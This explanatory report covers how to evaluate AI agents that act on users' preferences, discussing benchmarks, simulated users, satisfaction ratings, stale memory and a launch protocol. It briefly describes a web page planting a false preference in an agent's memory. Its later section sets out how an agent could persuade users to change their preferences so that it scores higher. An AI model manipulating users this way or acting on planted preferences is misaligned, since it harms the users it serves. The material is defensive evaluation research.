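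Calibration measures whether the agent's stated confidence matches its accuracy. When a calibrated agent reports 90 percent confidence, it is right 90 percent of the time. This catches overconfident agents that stop asking too early. However, an agent that gives every user in this population a 0.9 probability of being a saver is perfectly calibrated and still books A for everyone.

Evaluators need a separate count of unwanted irreversible actions, such as buying a nonrefundable ticket the user would have rejected. These actions are rare, so a short test can miss them. An agent that makes one such mistake per hundred bookings has a 5 percent chance of making none in 300. Evaluators also need to report how many tasks the agent finished, because an agent that never buys anything would make no such mistakes.

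### Whether the agent asks about the right things

Counting an agent's questions measures how much attention it demands, but not whether the answers mattered. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measures both with 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles and assigning nurses. A person or a simulated user knows facts that are missing from the agent's records. For each fact, a solver calculates the minimax regret of not knowing whether it is true, which is the loss that even the safest plan risks. Most facts that matter have a "twin" that sounds just as important but leaves the best plan unchanged. In one task, vehicle 1's 10:00 return deadline changes the best plan, but vehicle 2's 10:40 deadline doesn't. A travel version could pair the need for a refundable ticket with the need for a checked bag when every fare includes a bag.

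The three models that asked questions regularly learned 39 to 52 percent of the facts that mattered and 32 to 41 percent of the twins, so they were only slightly better at choosing questions than an agent that asks indiscriminately. The strongest, GPT-6.1 Sol, asked about eight questions per task, yet its first plan was unworkable in 58 percent of tasks. Its average loss was 0.60, on a scale where 0 is the best plan and 1 is an unworkable one. When Tang and colleagues gave it every fact at the start, its loss fell to 0.03, so it could plan well but didn't find out what it needed to know.

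The rules make asking harder than it would be in practice. Users answer only questions about specific objects, so the agent learns nothing by asking "Any other constraints?", although a real traveller might well mention a sick parent in reply.

### Preferences that appear during the task

*ACCORD* (2026) tests agents on four kinds of preference:

- Withheld: the user has a preference, such as a shoe size, but reveals it only if the agent asks.
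- Flexible: the user would accept an option that lacks the feature, and the agent gets partial credit for it.
- Unachievable: no option satisfies the preference, so the agent has to say so and find out what the user would accept instead.
- Triggered: the user forms the preference only when the agent mentions a feature, such as a meal on board.

The benchmark has 100 shopping scenarios, with a catalogue of 1.2 million products, and 100 travel scenarios, with about 14 options for each booking. Shopping scenarios average about five preferences and travel scenarios about eleven. GPT-5.1 simulates the user.

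Five models attempted the tasks with two prompts. The ordinary prompt asks for a short rationale before each action. The "uncertainty" prompt also makes the agent declare whether it is unsure about any relevant preference. It must write to the user if it is unsure and act otherwise. The task score is the average share of preferences satisfied, with unfinished tasks counting as zero.

| Model | Shopping, ordinary prompt | Shopping, uncertainty prompt | Travel, ordinary prompt | Travel, uncertainty prompt |
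|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.08 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.82 |

The uncertainty prompt did not reliably improve any model's results, and it made two models much worse. Llama and DeepSeek asked so many questions that they often ran out of turns, and Llama finished only 22.5 percent of its travel tasks, down from 95.7 percent. Claude sent 7.5 messages per completed travel task instead of 4.5, with almost no improvement. No model satisfied every preference in more than 30 percent of scenarios with either prompt. All five models are now old, so the scores probably understate what current agents can do.

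With the ordinary prompt, the models' scores for each kind of preference ranged as follows:

| Preference | Shopping | Travel |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld | 0.71–0.80 | 0.66–0.88 |
| Flexible | 0.87–0.93 | 0.78–0.95 |
| Unachievable | 0.61–0.82 | 0.42–0.61 |
| Triggered | 0.09–0.23 | 0.38–0.66 |

*ACCORD* calls triggered preferences the hardest in both shopping and travel, but in travel three of the five models scored lower on unachievable ones. The shopping scores for triggered preferences are also uncertain, because the 100 scenarios contain only about 35 of them. When the agent mentioned the right feature, the simulated user revealed the triggered preference only 78 percent of the time in shopping and 75 percent in travel, so some of the failures were not the agent's.

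By contrast, Dong et al. and Nguyen-Hien et al. improved results by calculating what each question was worth. Both findings can hold, because declaring "I am unsure" doesn't involve comparing possible questions or estimating whether an answer would change the choice.

The tasks differ too. A value-of-information calculation needs a list of possible answers, but a traveller who has never thought about meals on board has no answer to give. To cover triggered preferences, the calculation would have to treat showing an option as another way of asking. *ACCORD* tested no method that calculates the value of a question, so it is unclear how much one would help there.

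### Simulated users with hidden utility functions

*ACCORD* gives every preference the same weight, so a traveller who gets four minor wishes but not the refundable ticket that matters most to them would count as 80 percent satisfied. To measure regret instead, an evaluator needs to know each user's utility function, which is possible if the evaluator invents the users and defines their utility functions.

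Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin (2026), in *Let's Have a Conversation*, did this for school timetables in San Francisco. Their agent helps someone assign ten schools to three possible start times, which allows 59,049 schedules. A language model plays a parent, principal or official whose hidden utility for schedule s is

U(s) = w₁f₁(s) + w₂f₂(s) + w₃f₃(s)

Here f₁ is 0, 0.5 or 1 depending on when the person's own school starts. The term f₂ is 1 if no start time has more students than the person will tolerate, and f₃ is 1 if start times change little enough on average. The weights add up to 1. The simulated person hints at this function through remarks such as "mornings are hard for our families" rather than stating it. The score is U(s) divided by the person's highest achievable utility, U*, so regret is (1 − score) × U*.

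The researchers combined 109 utility functions with two ways of speaking and two kinds of feedback to create 436 simulated people. After a single exchange, their best agent scored 0.70 on average and found an optimal schedule for 16.7 percent of them. After a full conversation, it scored 0.93 and found an optimal schedule for 65.1 percent. These figures imply that the people who did not get an optimal schedule after a full conversation lost about a fifth of their achievable utility on average. The agent succeeded for 73 percent of people who spoke precisely and 57 percent of those who spoke vaguely, although both groups had the same utility functions.

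Unlike real people, these simulated people had a tool that told them whether each proposed schedule was the best possible for them. Drossman and colleagues also scored the best schedule found at any point in the conversation, though a real person might settle for a worse one. A developer could test a flight-booking agent the same way, by simulating savers, time-pressed travellers and people with sick parents, and hiding their utilities from the agent.

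### How simulated users differ from people

Language models are convenient test users, but they are often easier to serve than people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 language models playing customers in the same 165 airline and retail tasks. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6 percent of the time with people and up to 77.8 percent with simulated users. Simulated customers tended to supply every detail at once, stay polite and complain less. Very short messages made up 29 percent of people's turns but 1 percent of GPT-4o's.

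The automatic scores also differed from the judgments of the people they were supposed to represent. Participants considered 70.6 percent of the conversations scored as failures to be successful, and a third of those scored as successes to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. In a small trial, giving a simulator information about how people behave made some of its behavior more realistic but lowered its overall resemblance to people.

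Simulators can also hide differences between groups of users. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested an older agent, GPT-4o, on retail tasks with people from four countries. Among US participants, the agent succeeded for 50.6 percent of white speakers of Standard American English (SAE) and 39.4 percent of Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Among those aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1 and 33.4 percent. Results with simulated users differed from those with real users by an average of 12 percentage points for SAE and 20 for AAVE. Replacing one simulator with another changed the agent's success rate by up to nine points.

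Tests with simulated users both underestimated and overestimated the agent's success with US participants. The agent succeeded with participants in 31 percent of attempts at tasks where it had always failed with simulated users, and in 39 percent of attempts at tasks where it had succeeded with simulated users 60 percent of the time. Part of the first gap may be due to selection, since an agent that fails a task in five simulated runs might still succeed in further runs.

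Recordings of real people can make a simulator more realistic. When 19 people played the user in Tang and colleagues' planning tasks, 43 percent of their replies to a wrong plan rejected it or hinted at a problem without giving the fact needed to correct it. A standard simulator left out the fact in only 7 percent of its replies to a wrong plan, while a simulator fitted to the recordings left it out in 48 percent. The fitted simulator was also about twice as close to people as the standard one across 11 measures of how they reply. However, the participants were reading facts from notes, so the recordings don't show how people behave when they are unsure what they want.

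### Why satisfaction is weak evidence

Participants in Project Deal rated the stronger and weaker models' deals as about equally fair, but Anthropic found that the stronger model got better prices. For the same item, sellers with the stronger model, Opus, got $2.68 more on average than sellers with Haiku, and buyers with Opus paid $2.45 less. These differences are large in a market with a median price of $12. Opus users also completed about two more deals each. Yet they were only slightly more satisfied with their deals, and the difference was not statistically significant.

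Participants ranked the results of all four runs of the market without knowing which models had represented them. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus run and 11 the Haiku run. At least 20 would have had to prefer the Opus run for the result to be statistically significant, so the lack of significance doesn't prove that people can't tell the difference. The fairness scale ran from unfair to one party to unfair to the other, so deals that were unfair in opposite directions could average out to "fair".

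Ratings can also rise for reasons unrelated to the quality of a decision. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2025) found in an experiment with 1,000 people that participants considered assistants that shared their opinions more competent and trustworthy. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), personalizing an AI's advice with context about participants changed their decisions, but their ratings of it stayed about the same, except that they felt more influenced.

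Satisfaction ratings still help show whether an agent is annoying or hard to use. But a traveller who never saw flight C can give flight A five stars, so the developer also needs evidence of which flight that traveller would have chosen after seeing both.

### Letting some users choose for themselves

Developers can get this evidence by letting users make a small random sample of the decisions themselves. For each one, the agent records its choice without telling the user. The user then picks from several options, including the agent's choice, shown in random order with their full terms. The developer books the user's pick and keeps it out of the agent's training data until after scoring.

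The share of users whose choices the agent matches doesn't measure how badly it serves the rest. If 90 percent of users are savers and everyone chooses without error, an agent that always picks A matches 90 percent of users. The developer should therefore also ask users who picked something else how much cheaper the agent's option would have to be for them to switch. A time-pressed traveller who picked C would need a $310 discount on A, which equals the regret from booking A.

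To encourage honest answers, the developer can draw a discount at random and switch the user to the agent's option if the discount is at least as large as the one they named. This costs the developer some money, but a few hundred answers are enough for a first estimate. Asking users to repeat some choices later would show how consistent they are, which matters because no agent can be expected to match inconsistent choices perfectly.

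The check is limited because people can overlook a bag fee or pick badly from a long list, and a small sample will miss rare needs. The sample should include enough people from each group the agent serves, especially those who write briefly or vaguely.

### When stored preferences go out of date

An agent that passes every test at launch can get worse simply because its users change. Suppose it gives "saver" a probability of 0.95, and users have a 2 percent chance each month of switching from one type to the other. After a year without new evidence, the probability should be

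0.5 + 0.45 × 0.96¹² = 0.78

The agent should then book B instead of A. If it treats the old estimate as permanent, it will keep booking A.

*VitaBench 2.0* (2026) follows a simulated user who stops wanting spicy food and pork and starts wanting Cantonese dishes. The agent handled the change better when it kept rewriting its memory as a summary than when it retrieved old records. An agent should sometimes notice a change before the user mentions it, which *HorizonBench* (2026) tests with life events that imply a new preference. For an agent that books travel, such an event might be the birth of a child, which would make a nine-hour layover much less acceptable.

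Keeping an outdated preference is sometimes better than deleting it. *HabitusMem* (2026) labels it as no longer applicable, which helps the agent recognize the same preference in different words and avoid acting on it. Evaluators can borrow two separate scores from *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), which measure whether an answer follows the newer preference and whether the older one improperly influences it. A generic answer fails the first test and passes the second. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, criticizes the many tests that reward agents only for following stored preferences, because an agent can also follow them for too long or apply them too broadly.

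An apparent change of taste can also be an attack, for example if a web page plants a note that the user now prefers a certain brand. *CAPTURE* (2026) tries to distinguish real changes from attacks. Its advantage in tracking preferences was smaller on the histories of 40 real people than on histories the researchers had simulated, which is another reason to test on data the developer didn't create. A developer can at least record where each stored preference came from and ask the user before acting on one that came from a seller's page.

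### Agents that change the preferences they are scored on

The problem is harder when the agent itself causes the change in preferences. Suppose a developer scores an agent by each user's utility at the time of each trip. Booking A for a saver scores 100 per trip. The agent could instead book C once, which scores 0, and use that trip to persuade the saver that layovers are unbearable. If the user becomes time-pressed, each later C booking scores 160. Over two trips, persuasion totals 160 and booking A totals 200, but over three trips persuasion totals 320 and booking A totals 300. Regret on the later trips is zero by the user's new preferences, but by the original ones the user loses $100 each time.

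Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give a formal version of this problem. A person's preferences θ are part of the situation, and the agent's action can affect both the next state of the world and the next θ. The developer has to choose which θ judges each action. Using the current one,

Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θₜ)

can reward persuasion, as in the example. Here R is the person's evaluation of an action a that takes the world from state s to the next state. Using the initial θ for every step can lock people into tastes they would otherwise outgrow, and using the final θ gives the agent even more freedom to persuade. Scoring only the next step removes some incentives but not all, since clickbait pays off immediately.

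Carroll and colleagues compare eight such objectives and find that each either allows undesirable influence or is too cautious. One objective they propose permits influence only if every version of the person would consider the result at least as good as having no agent. This rules out the persuasion above, because the original saver objects, but it can also rule out nearly everything useful the agent could do.

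Their definition of influence is more practical for monitoring than any of the objectives. An agent influences preferences if they develop differently than they would have without it. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) builds on this by limiting both the total shift from a baseline and the shift at each step. A developer could estimate the shift by randomly giving some users a version that never makes unprompted suggestions, then comparing the two groups' own choices over time. If users of the full agent come to value an hour at $36 and the others at $30, the agent has influenced their preferences. The comparison can't show whether it informed people or manipulated them, so someone has to read a sample of the conversations.

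The shift may be small. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), covert persuasion moved people's views on a universal basic income by only 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth as much as one openly persuasive conversation. Reliably detecting an effect that small would take about 13,600 users in each group. Tastes in travel may be easier to change than political views, and an agent that serves someone for years has much longer than eight weeks to change them.

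### A test protocol

1. Before testing, set limits for mean regret, the worst-off tenth, calibration errors, questions per task and unwanted irreversible actions.
2. Write simulated users with hidden utility functions. Include unusual tastes, vague speakers, preferences that appear only during the task, and at least one need that the agent's preference model leaves out.
3. Run each task twice, once with the agent having to ask and once with all the information supplied, to separate failures to ask from failures to plan or carry out the task.
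4. Compare the agent with simple alternatives, such as one default for everyone and a fixed set of questions. Test every underlying model that users might get, including the cheaper ones.
5. Have people from each main group of users repeat a sample of easy and hard tasks. If the ranking of agents changes, trust the people and correct the simulator.
6. Let the agent make recommendations without buying anything, and compare its picks with choices that users make themselves.
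7. Launch with low spending limits and cancellable purchases. Raise the limits only for kinds of purchase in which the worst-off tenth stays within the limit from step 1.
8. Keep a small random sample of users' own choices and a comparison group after launch. Check errors by user group and by the age of the stored preference, and repeat the earlier steps whenever the model, the memory system or the catalogue changes substantially.
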